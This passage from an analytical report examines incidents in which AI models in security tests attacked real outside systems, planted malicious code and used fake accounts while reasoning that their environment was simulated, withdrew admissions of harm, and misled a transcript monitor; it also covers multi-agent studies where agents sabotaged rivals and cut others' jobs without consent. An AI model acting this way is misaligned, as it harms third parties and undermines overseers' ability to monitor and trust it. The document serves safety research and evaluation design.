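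The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The share had fallen to about 15% by the 250th action and was close to zero when the model published the package. If the model had simply trusted the prompt, it should have become more suspicious over time. The share rose again, to about 40%, just after the software condensed the model's record of its earlier work for the second time, which suggests that the accumulated record was sustaining its belief that the systems were simulated.

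The answers also depended on who might read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. These results show that something other than the evidence influenced what the model reported, but not that it was knowingly dishonest. Anthropic found no sign of knowing dishonesty in the model's reasoning.

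### Replaying the runs with edited evidence

A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers alter what a model has just seen at a chosen point in a transcript, restart it from there, and record what it does next. Anthropic calls this resampling. If a false belief was the only cause of an attack, correcting the belief should end the attack.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
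|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs of the real internet | It said that the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but acted outside the exercise in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the machine was live on the public internet | It never continued with the original plan, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | It dealt with the real system in 67% of replays instead of 69% |
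| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model | The real company's name replaced by an invented one | It stopped in none of the replays instead of 5.5% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | It stopped in every replay |

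The first row is the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis. Mythos 5 began to suspect it was on the real internet and behaved as before. In one reply, it said the site looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". It stopped when it was certain it would do real harm, but not when it merely suspected it.

Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real. Its mistake was to assume that it was allowed to access anything it could reach. When the researchers asked whether it had permission to access the system, it answered yes in 75% of samples, but when they asked who had given that permission, it answered every time that nobody had. In replays of the original run, it raised the question of permission unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

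The internal model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, was partly luck. When researchers replayed the run from the point at which the model recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic doesn't know how likely it was to stop later. If every ten further actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance, it would have taken about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped.

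The researchers also gave Mythos 5 a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that this "momentum" contributed to the biased reading of the evidence, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

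All these replays start from a transcript in which the model has already done a lot, including some harmful things, so they may make models look more persistent than they would be from a fresh start. Other AI models also graded most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions, such as the first row of the table, more than the absolute percentages.

### What the interpretability tools add

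Interpretability research tries to identify what a model represents internally, apart from what it writes. One of Anthropic's tools describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of them (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. A second tool compares internal activity with the activity that usually precedes a given word. It found matches for words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", slightly more often in sentences about the simulation than in comparable sentences (11.6% against 8.2%).

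This might mean that the model had doubts it did not express. But the first tool can produce false details, and the second yields only single words. Anthropic also looked at 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 4% of them, the first tool repeatedly described the model as rationalising, for example as building a justification for continuing. The model was openly writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the tool may only have been describing that text. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. The replays and the fresh copies support the case for biased reasoning without these results or any claim about what the model privately believed.

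### Repeating the scenario with other models

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, with a challenge that the model could solve only by leaving the permitted area. It counted a run as severe if the model took at least one action such as breaking into a third party's system, planting malicious software or deceiving a person. Across 150 runs, the share that were severe was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

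The results did not improve steadily from older models to newer ones, although in July Anthropic had thought the incidents consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%, lower than the two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate at 12%. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier whose result later models did not repeat. A related test showed a clearer decline. It used ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without pushing against the limits of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried this in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

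Anthropic gives several cautions about the main figures. An automated auditor ran the scenario and tried to bring out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Nobody knows how often a model in ordinary use meets an impossible task with unclear limits. In every severe run, the model had correctly described its surroundings as fake in some way. In about a quarter of its severe runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots.

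The last caution affects the comparison between models as well as the percentages. A newer model might do less harm because it is more careful about real people, or because it suspects a test and behaves well for the testers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's own estimates of how often an internal awareness of being tested shaped a model's behaviour in Anthropic's audits: 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes behaviour. In the simulated incident, it seems to have made harmful actions more likely, since models took them only after deciding that the scene was fake, but elsewhere it could make them less likely.

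### METR, and a second incident in Britain

METR had agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and to employees, whom Anthropic would allow to share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks from early September, with an option to extend. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December 2026. In October it published a separate review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based solely on Anthropic's August risk report. Nearly everything known about the four incidents therefore comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, although it has released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its interpretation.

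The nearest thing to an outside check is a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI ran its own capture-the-flag challenge with Mythos 5 and deliberately gave the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet and could not yet tell when the agent understood it was acting in the real world.

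AISI's researchers then repeated their evaluation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. These findings agree with Anthropic's replays and come from researchers outside the company. They found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it thinks it is in a simulation.

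Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they recognise when they are being evaluated. The 82% and 33% figures can't settle this, because both come from simulations.

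### The five questions for the exercise

If the system is the whole exercise, including the model, its requirement was to measure the model's skill without harming anyone outside the exercise, and nobody disputes that this was the right goal.

The domain assumption (W) was that the environment had no connection to the internet. If that had been true, no outsider could have come to harm, whatever the model did. This part of the requirement (R) therefore followed from W without the specification (S), so nobody needed to write down which systems the model could attack. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", and when W turned out to be false, the argument included no other protection for outsiders.

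At Warsaw, only the designers could hold a false belief about the runway, since the braking software had no beliefs and could not question why the wheels were carrying so little weight. In Anthropic's exercises, the designers passed their false belief to the model in the prompt, and the model then encountered contrary evidence that they had not seen. The model was therefore in a better position than its designers to correct the mistake. The internal research model's reasoning did address whether its internet was real, but it wrongly concluded that it was simulated.

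Whether the model met its specification depends on which document counts as the specification. The prompt asked for the flag and set no limits on where to look, so attacking an outside machine did not violate it. But Anthropic also has a general specification for its models, Claude's Constitution. The passage that cheema quotes allows a model to suspect a test but says that "it's also prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". Mythos 5 did not do this. Verification against the Constitution could in principle have found this failure, but Anthropic concedes that its testing before release did not. It had never tested the model on a security exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no solution within its scope.

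The answer to the last of the five questions, whether the parts fitted together, is also no. Anthropic wrote a prompt that was correct for a sealed environment, but the environment Irregular supplied was not sealed. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. It does not say in its accounts whether they had agreed in writing that the environment would be isolated. If they had, the interface specification was breached, as with the units in the Mars Climate Orbiter's file. If each company merely assumed that the other understood, the specification was missing, as with the Mars Polar Lander's touchdown signal. Irregular might describe the misunderstanding differently. It told Axios that its own investigation was still going on (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

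### Would one repair have been enough?

At least four things contributed to the harm, and each suggests its own repair.

| Contributor | Repair | Would it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| False assumption about the connection | Seal the environment | Yes in all four incidents, provided that no model broke out |
| Gap between the two companies | One of them tests the seal before every run | Yes, if somebody then closed the connection |
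| Missing scope requirement | State in the prompt which systems the model may attack | Probably for Opus 4.7, doubtful for Mythos 5 |
| The model's disposition | Train against biased reasoning and recklessness | Less harm, but probably not none |

Sealing the environment is the only repair in the table that works however the model behaves. After its own incident, AISI (2026) likewise wrote that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Testing for a leak is also easy, because somebody only has to try to reach an outside address from inside. But a company can't seal off an agent that has to act on real systems, such as one that orders drugs or writes software, so isolation protects the tests but not the later use.

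Correcting the prompt but leaving the connection open would have been a much weaker fix than closing it. Anthropic thought in July that Claude might have behaved differently if it had known it had internet access. The British incident suggests that Mythos 5 would sometimes have overstepped anyway, because the access there was deliberate, not the result of a misconfiguration.

A statement of scope looks promising for Opus 4.7, which stopped completely when a note from the operator prohibited access. The statement would have had to identify particular machines, because a rule to attack only the systems of the company in the scenario would not clearly have excluded a real company with nearly the same name. For Mythos 5, a reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns. The researchers gave that reminder after the model had settled on its plan, and a limit stated at the start might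 have kept it from adopting the plan. Nobody has published a test of such a limit on the original exercise.

A working way to quit, or a check that the challenge was still solvable, would probably have prevented two of the attacks without any change to the models' training. Both the internal research model and the early Opus 4.6 began to look elsewhere only after they had lost their targets. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the internal model's run with instructions that let it end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding the target gone. Opus 4.6 had been trying to quit during its own run.

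The disposition is harder to repair because Anthropic has not found a single cause for it. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic had a few early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was legitimately blocked, and it trained one version with them and one without. It chose the version without them, a decision it now regrets, because employees found that version much more usable and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the normal variation. In a later comparison, a version trained with a wider set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for Mythos 5 (lower is better). The training seems to help, but it leaves some of the behaviour in place.

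Training may also have taught the model to assume that its environment was simulated. Anthropic trains Claude in many simulated environments, so a model that concludes "this isn't real" during training is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying the situation wasn't real. Anthropic thinks its models may lean towards this conclusion whenever they are unsure, which became dangerous in a test connected to real systems.

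Biased reasoning can also weaken monitoring. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A newer monitor that blocks actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably in Anthropic's tests.

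Since August, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models without the usual security filters to verify isolation before each evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, state what is in scope and monitor the run as it happens. It also asks them to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". In Zave and Jackson's terms, the claim is indicative and belongs to W, while the instruction is optative and belongs to S. A model may still disobey the instruction, but the instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake. The claim would then be false and would give the model a reason to think that nothing it reaches is real.

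## Teams of language-model agents: sound parts and failed wholes

Anthropic's security tests went wrong partly where the work of two companies met. Developers create similar boundaries when they split a job among several AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools, that exchange messages and results. Developers hope that specialised agents will work in parallel and check each other's results. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) observed that such teams often do little better than a single agent on popular benchmarks, and set out to classify what goes wrong.

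### Fourteen kinds of failure

The researchers collected 1,642 traces, each a complete record of one run, from seven open-source systems. In two of these, ChatDev and MetaGPT, agents play roles in a software company, such as programmer and tester. Other systems solve mathematics problems, use everyday apps or run general errands.

Human experts first read 150 traces without a fixed list of failures, named the failures they saw, and grouped them into 14 kinds. Three annotators then worked in rounds. In each round they independently labelled a few of these traces, compared their labels and refined the definitions, until they agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of labels on which annotators agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance alone gave 50% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.88 would mean they agreed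 on 94% of labels. A language model labelled the full collection. Its agreement with the human labels was lower, with a kappa of 0.77.

| Category | Share of failures | Most frequent kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
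| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

"Misalignment" here means that agents coordinate poorly with one another, whether or not their goals match what people want. The percentages are shares of the failures found, and one trace can contain several failures. They depend on the mix of systems and tasks studied. An earlier version of the paper gave 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes.

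### The phone agent and the supervisor

In one trace, a supervisor agent needed information from a user's phone and asked a second agent, which operated the phone app, to log in. The phone agent knew from the app's documentation that the username had to be in a particular format. It did not tell the supervisor, and the supervisor did not ask what was wrong with the login details. After several failed attempts, the supervisor gave up on the task.

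The supervisor could supply the user's details and the phone agent knew the format, so together they had what the login required. The login would probably have worked if the phone agent had explained the format in one sentence, or if the supervisor had asked one question about it. The phone agent may even have done its job as written, if that job was to try the login and report the result.

Withholding information accounts for only 0.85% of the failures in the collection. Failing to ask for clarification, which was the supervisor's part in the mistake, is eight times as common.

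### Better prompts and a new structure

Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of repair on two of the systems. They rewrote the agents' prompts to make roles and checks clearer, and changed how the agents worked together. ChatDev had moved work through a fixed sequence of phases, but the new structure allowed work to go back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the reviewers' comments had been addressed. In AG2, which solves mathematics problems, they divided the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier.

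| System and test | Original | Better prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short coding exercises | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The percentages in the first row match 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, so the largest gain was only five more successful programs, and more than half still failed with the better structure. With GPT-4, the new structure for mathematics hardly helped.

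### Is failure between agents a separate category?

Giving every agent a good specification and checking the results properly would eliminate part of the middle category. An agent can act against its own reasoning or drift from its task on its own. Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification have more to do with other agents, but together they make up less than 10% of all failures.

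The phone agent's silence could also go under either of the other headings. A designer could have told the agent to report any special login requirements, and a verifier could have noticed that the same login kept failing. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because several causes can interact.

However, an adequate specification for the phone agent depends on what the supervisor knows and needs, so nobody can write it by studying the phone agent alone. The category can be treated as a specification problem only if the specification also covers how the team communicates. Written roles and procedures reduce design failures, but according to *ToMAS* (2026), misalignment between agents persists.

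Cemri and colleagues' list may also be incomplete for agents that serve different people and keep private records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes some failures that match nothing on the list, such as an agent never discovering that another has the capability it needs.

### Two correct agents and one patient

A system can fail even if each of its parts is correct, because each part's specification covers only that part's inputs and actions. Suppose the hospital now has two ordering agents, one for heart drugs and one for painkillers. The requirement is that no patient receives two drugs that interact dangerously. Each agent must read the patient's chart, choose a drug that does not interact with anything on it, and enter the order.

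| Time | Heart agent | Pain agent | Drugs on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Reads the chart | | None |
| 9:00:20 | | Reads the chart | None |
| 9:01:00 | Orders warfarin | | Warfarin |
| 9:01:20 | | Orders ibuprofen | Warfarin, ibuprofen |

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. Both agents have met their specifications, S1 and S2, but the patient is in danger, so the two specifications together do not imply the requirement R (S1, S2 ⊬ R).

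A test could easily miss this. If each agent reads the chart at a random moment within the same hour and enters its order a minute later, the chance that they overlap is 1 − (59/60)², or 3.3%.

If each agent had to check the chart again after ordering and cancel its order if it found a conflict, both would cancel and the patient would get neither drug. A fix that works is to have the chart reject an order if anything has changed since the agent read it. The pain agent would then have to read the chart again, find warfarin and choose another painkiller. But this rule is a property of the chart, so neither agent's specification would mention it.

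Telephone engineers call this kind of trouble feature interaction. Suppose Ann's phone blocks calls to Carl, and Bob forwards his calls to Carl. Ann dials Bob and reaches Carl. The blocking feature correctly allowed a call to Bob's number, and the forwarding feature did what Bob had asked. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, lists feature interaction as an example in *Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides on systems that misbehave as a whole. Even if engineers verify every component and every property they require of the whole, the system can fail because of a property nobody thought of. Sometimes that property can't be described at the level of the parts, just as a traffic jam can't be described as a property of a single car.

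In *Composing Safe Systems*, Rushby recommends partitioning, which prevents components from affecting each other in unintended ways, and working out what each component must assume about the others. Partitioning would not save the hospital's patient, because both agents have to treat the same person. Working out the assumptions might, because it could reveal that each agent assumes the chart will stay unchanged for a minute.

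### Safety goals that only partly decompose

Jennifer Black and Philip Koopman, who later analysed the Cruise crash, asked how far engineers can break a safety goal for a whole system into goals for its parts. Their *Indirect Control Path Analysis and Goal Coverage Strategies* (2008) proposed a method for doing this, especially for projects that split development among several teams. *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems* (2009) defined mathematically which behaviours decompose and which are emergent.

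In simplified form, let G be the safety goal and G1 and G2 the goals for two parts. G decomposes fully if it holds in exactly those cases where G1 and G2 both hold. It can fall short of this in two ways:

- Both parts meet their goals, but the system violates G.
- One part misses its goal, but the system still satisfies G, perhaps because the other part compensates.

Black and Koopman identified special cases in which a goal can be partially decomposed. The hospital has such a goal, because the rule "Order nothing that interacts with a drug on the chart" prevents every dangerous combination except those that arise when the agents' work overlaps.

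In a test of the method on a semi-autonomous vehicle, monitors checked the goals of the vehicle and of its subsystems while the vehicle ran. The vehicle sometimes violated a safety goal even though the subsystem monitors had found nothing wrong.

### Stronger models and larger teams

Cemri and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o, which current models far surpass. Newer models are better at some kinds of coordination, but individual ability does not reliably carry over to teams.

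Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave the same requests to a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, and to teams in which each person had an agent. One setting was a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a routine appointment. A run counted as successful for that patient only if the clinic saw the patient in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment. These are the results when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls:

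| Model | Coordinator | Team | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 25.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 14.8 |

The model with the best coordinator also lost the most by working in a team. Each row compares a model with itself on the same requests, so a lack of individual skill can't explain the gaps.

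Missing information wasn't usually the problem for Opus 5 either. In 80% of the cases where its team failed a patient in these scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, and in 57% the agent handling the patient had them. That agent often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Across the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams did better when the agents could not message each other (81.0%) than when they could (69.5%), although they could still leave notes in patients' records.

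Three instructions largely fixed this. They required agents to give urgent patients a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and book before ending a call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a coordinator without the instructions. This supports the view that failures between agents are failures of specification, but the researchers wrote the instructions for a clinic whose failures they could study. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which tested 11 models on tasks that each could solve alone, also found that a simple fix recovered some of the performance they lost by collaborating.

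In another of Paliskara and colleagues' settings, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16. Each user had described only their own jobs, so the requirement to spend the budget on the most valuable jobs overall applied to the group but had not been given to any agent. Adding an agent to lead the team improved the results at every team size.

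A higher group score can come with worse behaviour. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent, and runs where they did this usually scored higher.

#### What changed between generations

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared several generations of Claude. Groups of up to 80 agents wrote a computer game together, and the games were bad whichever model they used. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, many proposed changes to the code conflicted and the agents abandoned them. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still merged most of their work.

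In a second experiment, four agents each held some of the facts needed for a decision, and the facts they had in common favoured the wrong choice. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Mythos 5 groups were therefore less prone than the others to the failure seen in the phone agent and its supervisor, but they still sometimes failed in the same way.

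Anthropic also set three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages without telling them about each other. Agents of every model tested sabotaged their rivals, for instance by locking accounts or running scripts that killed the others' processes. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Yet Mythos 5 had the highest rate of severe behaviour in Anthropic's simulated security incident, so a model that reaches truces with other agents may still act recklessly towards outsiders.

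Larger teams of identical models carry a further risk, because copies tend to make the same choice at once. In one run, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their separate versions of a project. In another experiment, agents competing for a limited job queue submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Sending frequent requests is a sensible way for one agent to get its job through, but it blocks the queue when every agent does it.

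*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) likewise found that scale alone did not explain performance. Among models with published weights, larger ones were not consistently better. Taken together, the language-model agents it tested scored about 6% at each of three difficulty levels.

#### A thousand agents and one proof

Large teams can succeed, however. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how 1,000 agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Attempts at an earlier version of the proof had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. This time one agent led the other 999, and all of them used a shared database to claim tasks and record finished work. Anthropic also gave them 59 intermediate statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier proof.

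The task suits a team because correct parts of a proof make a correct whole. If one agent proves B from A and another proves C from B, then C follows from A, provided that both mean exactly the same thing by B, which the proof checker enforces. Poor coordination can waste the agents' time, but it can't make the checker accept a false theorem. A clinic has no comparable check on whether its agents' separate decisions together produce good care.

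### Would aligned agents make a society safe?

In November 2026 Großmann argued that alignment does not compose. Showing that each AI system is aligned does not show that a group of them is, and aligning the group does not settle what happens when it meets people, institutions and competitors. For example, many public offices rely on the fact that sending in hundreds of comments or applications takes time and money. If agents make this cheap, each may file a legitimate application for its user, and together they may overwhelm the office. (Shah and colleagues would call this a structural risk.)

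Großmann cites Shen and colleagues, who built organisations of agents from models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents interacted substantially altered their collective decisions. Großmann concedes that none of the cited studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned initially.

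A good reply, given that concession, is that an agent fully aligned with people's interests would care about the overwhelmed office as well as its own user, so it might wait, combine its application with others or warn somebody. On this view, a harmful group is evidence that its members were not fully aligned, and aligning each one better would remove the harm. The truces between Mythos 5 agents give this reply some support, because changing the model made peaceful endings far more common.

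But agents with good intentions can cause harm when they lack information. The two hospital agents could both want only what is best for the patient and still order warfarin and ibuprofen within the same minute. An agent filing an application may have no way to know how many others are doing the same. Calling these agents misaligned just because harm followed would again make the claim untestable.

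People can also prevent such harm from outside the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Großmann cites, regard AI as a normal technology whose effects depend on people and institutions. An office can limit how many applications it accepts each day, and a hospital's chart can reject an order based on an old reading. Großmann agrees that institutions matter, but expects them to create new risks as they change in response to AI. The argument shows that alignment is not enough for safety, though the studies behind it do not establish how much harm well-aligned agents would still cause.

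## What the cases share, and whether wider definitions cover them

An investigator can ask the same five questions about cases as different as landing gear that carried too little weight and AI agents that jammed a queue. In the table, "mixed" means the answer is yes for one part of the case and no for another. "Disputed" means the answer depends on which document counts as the specification, on what the engineers had assumed, or on unpublished information.

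| Case | Was R what people wanted? | Did the system meet S? | Was W true? | Did W and S yield R? | Did the parts fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft blinded by debris | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Warsaw, 1993 | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | Mixed |
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Yes | No | Mixed | Yes | Mixed |
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 (probable cause) | Yes | Disputed | No | No | No |
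| Cruise, 2023 | Mixed | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 | Yes | No | Mixed | Yes | Disputed |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Mixed | No | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Claude security tests, 2026 | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes | No |
| Phone agent and supervisor | Yes | Disputed | Mixed | No | No |
| Agents at a job queue | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No | Yes |

Some entries are disputed because "specification" can mean different things. Claude met its specification if that means the prompt, but broke it if that means Claude's Constitution. Others are disputed because Cruise has never published its full specification. The entries for Cruise and GPT-4o in the first column are mixed because people did want taxis out of the traffic and chatbots that users like, but only within limits.

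No case has a plain "no" in the first column, so asking people what they wanted would not have been enough to prevent any of these failures. The orbiter, Waymo and GPT-4o each have a plain "no" in the second column, and ordinary verification could have caught those failures. The claim to test is therefore that Boehm's questions miss much of what went wrong in the other seven of the ten cases, and that sorting the work into alignment and safety misses it too.

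### Four classes of failure

The last three columns suggest four classes.

- **False assumption:** W is false, and R would have held if W had been true. The sealed test environment that was not sealed is the plainest example.
- **Missing or late requirement:** S lacks something that it needs in order to secure R in the world as it is. Cruise's taxi had no requirement to locate a person it had hit before moving off. Such a requirement is missing if somebody could have written it beforehand, and late if people could learn of it only from the system in use.
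- **Gap between parts:** one part relies on something that another part does not provide and that no specification makes it provide. The lander's touchdown signal belongs here, as does the phone agent's silence about the username.
- **Harmful combination:** each part gets what it needs from the others, but their joint effect violates R. Agents that each send frequent requests can block a queue for everyone.

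A failure can belong to several classes. The lander fits the first three, because each team held a false belief about the other's part and one added requirement would have fixed the problem. A false assumption caused the failure at Warsaw, and the emergency control that the commission proposed would have been a new requirement. The wrong units in the orbiter's file fit none of the classes, because two teams had agreed on newton-seconds and one program did not use them.

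Harmful combination has the weakest evidence. The hospital agents that ordered warfarin and ibuprofen are invented, the job queue was an experiment, and OpenAI's account of how its changes combined is a hypothesis. Waymo's recall report is better evidence because it describes a new prediction feature that set off an older, previously harmless one, but nobody outside the company can check whether each feature met its own specification.

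### Where the cases differ

People could have known about some of these faults long in advance. A test had produced the lander's false signal two and a half years before the landing, and any pilot could have told the A320's designers that crosswind landings often begin on one leg. Better communication would have helped in both cases, but not in the case of the spacecraft blinded by debris, because nobody could have predicted that particular outflow.

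The false beliefs were also held by different parties. At Warsaw, the designers built theirs into logic that had no way to check it. Cruise's software itself wrongly estimated where the woman was. In the Claude tests, the designers and the model shared a false belief, and only the model encountered the evidence against it. On 12 January 2026, Waymo's software consulted a human remote assistant, who was mistaken. Checking the designers' assumptions before release would not have revealed the false beliefs that arose later.

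Finally, some of the systems broke a written rule. Texas law covered the school buses, and OpenAI's Model Spec covered flattery. A tester can turn such a rule into a test without understanding why the system fails. No rule required Cruise's taxi to look for a person underneath it, so a tester would first have had to think of the danger.

### If validation covers everything

An engineer who follows the IEEE standard, which defines validation broadly, could object that validation covers all of these failures, and that the A320's designers and both Mars teams validated badly.

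The objection is right about the definition, but the mapping loses its main attraction if validation is defined that broadly, because validation then includes tasks other than choosing a goal. Examples are measuring the load on a landing leg in a crosswind, trying to reach an outside address from a test machine, and comparing two teams' documents. Settling every dispute about human values would not answer factual questions such as whether the aircraft's left wheels had touched down.

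Alignment is therefore hard to equate with validation. Validation in the narrow sense resembles choosing the right goal, but it misses false assumptions and gaps between parts. A broader definition covers those failures, but most of the work it includes doesn't resemble choosing a goal.

One response is to widen the definition of alignment by the same amount. Hollander comes close by including reliability in alignment. Alignment then matches broad validation again, but it also covers verification and most of safety, so the two words no longer distinguish two kinds of problem. Großmann's complaint about untestable claims of misalignment also applies.

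A smaller repair works better, which is to match alignment with narrow validation plus only those assumptions in W that concern what people want. One example is OpenAI's assumption that users approve of responses that serve them well. A developer who gets such an assumption wrong will train a model towards the wrong objective, so checking it is alignment work on almost any definition. The repaired match covers the thumbs-up signal but leaves out the landing gear, the touchdown sensors and the open internet connection, which somebody still has to check.

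Giving that work a new name does not assign it to anyone. Even if the lander's managers had called comparing the leg and software specifications "validation", the project would still have needed a systems engineer with time to do it.

### Would a capable, aligned system ask or stop?

Perhaps the system itself could catch what its designers missed. A hospital agent that understood medicine and cared about the patient might doubt an allergy field that read "none known" and ask a nurse. The A320's braking logic could not question its inputs this way, but a language model can, so this objection gets stronger as models improve.

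The Claude incidents support both sides. The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company, though it rarely did so in replays. Anthropic asked the model whether it would continue if it were certain its target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing what it would do. When researchers replayed its deliberation with only unambiguous signs of the real internet, it never tried to engage those targets, but it always looked for others that might be simulated.

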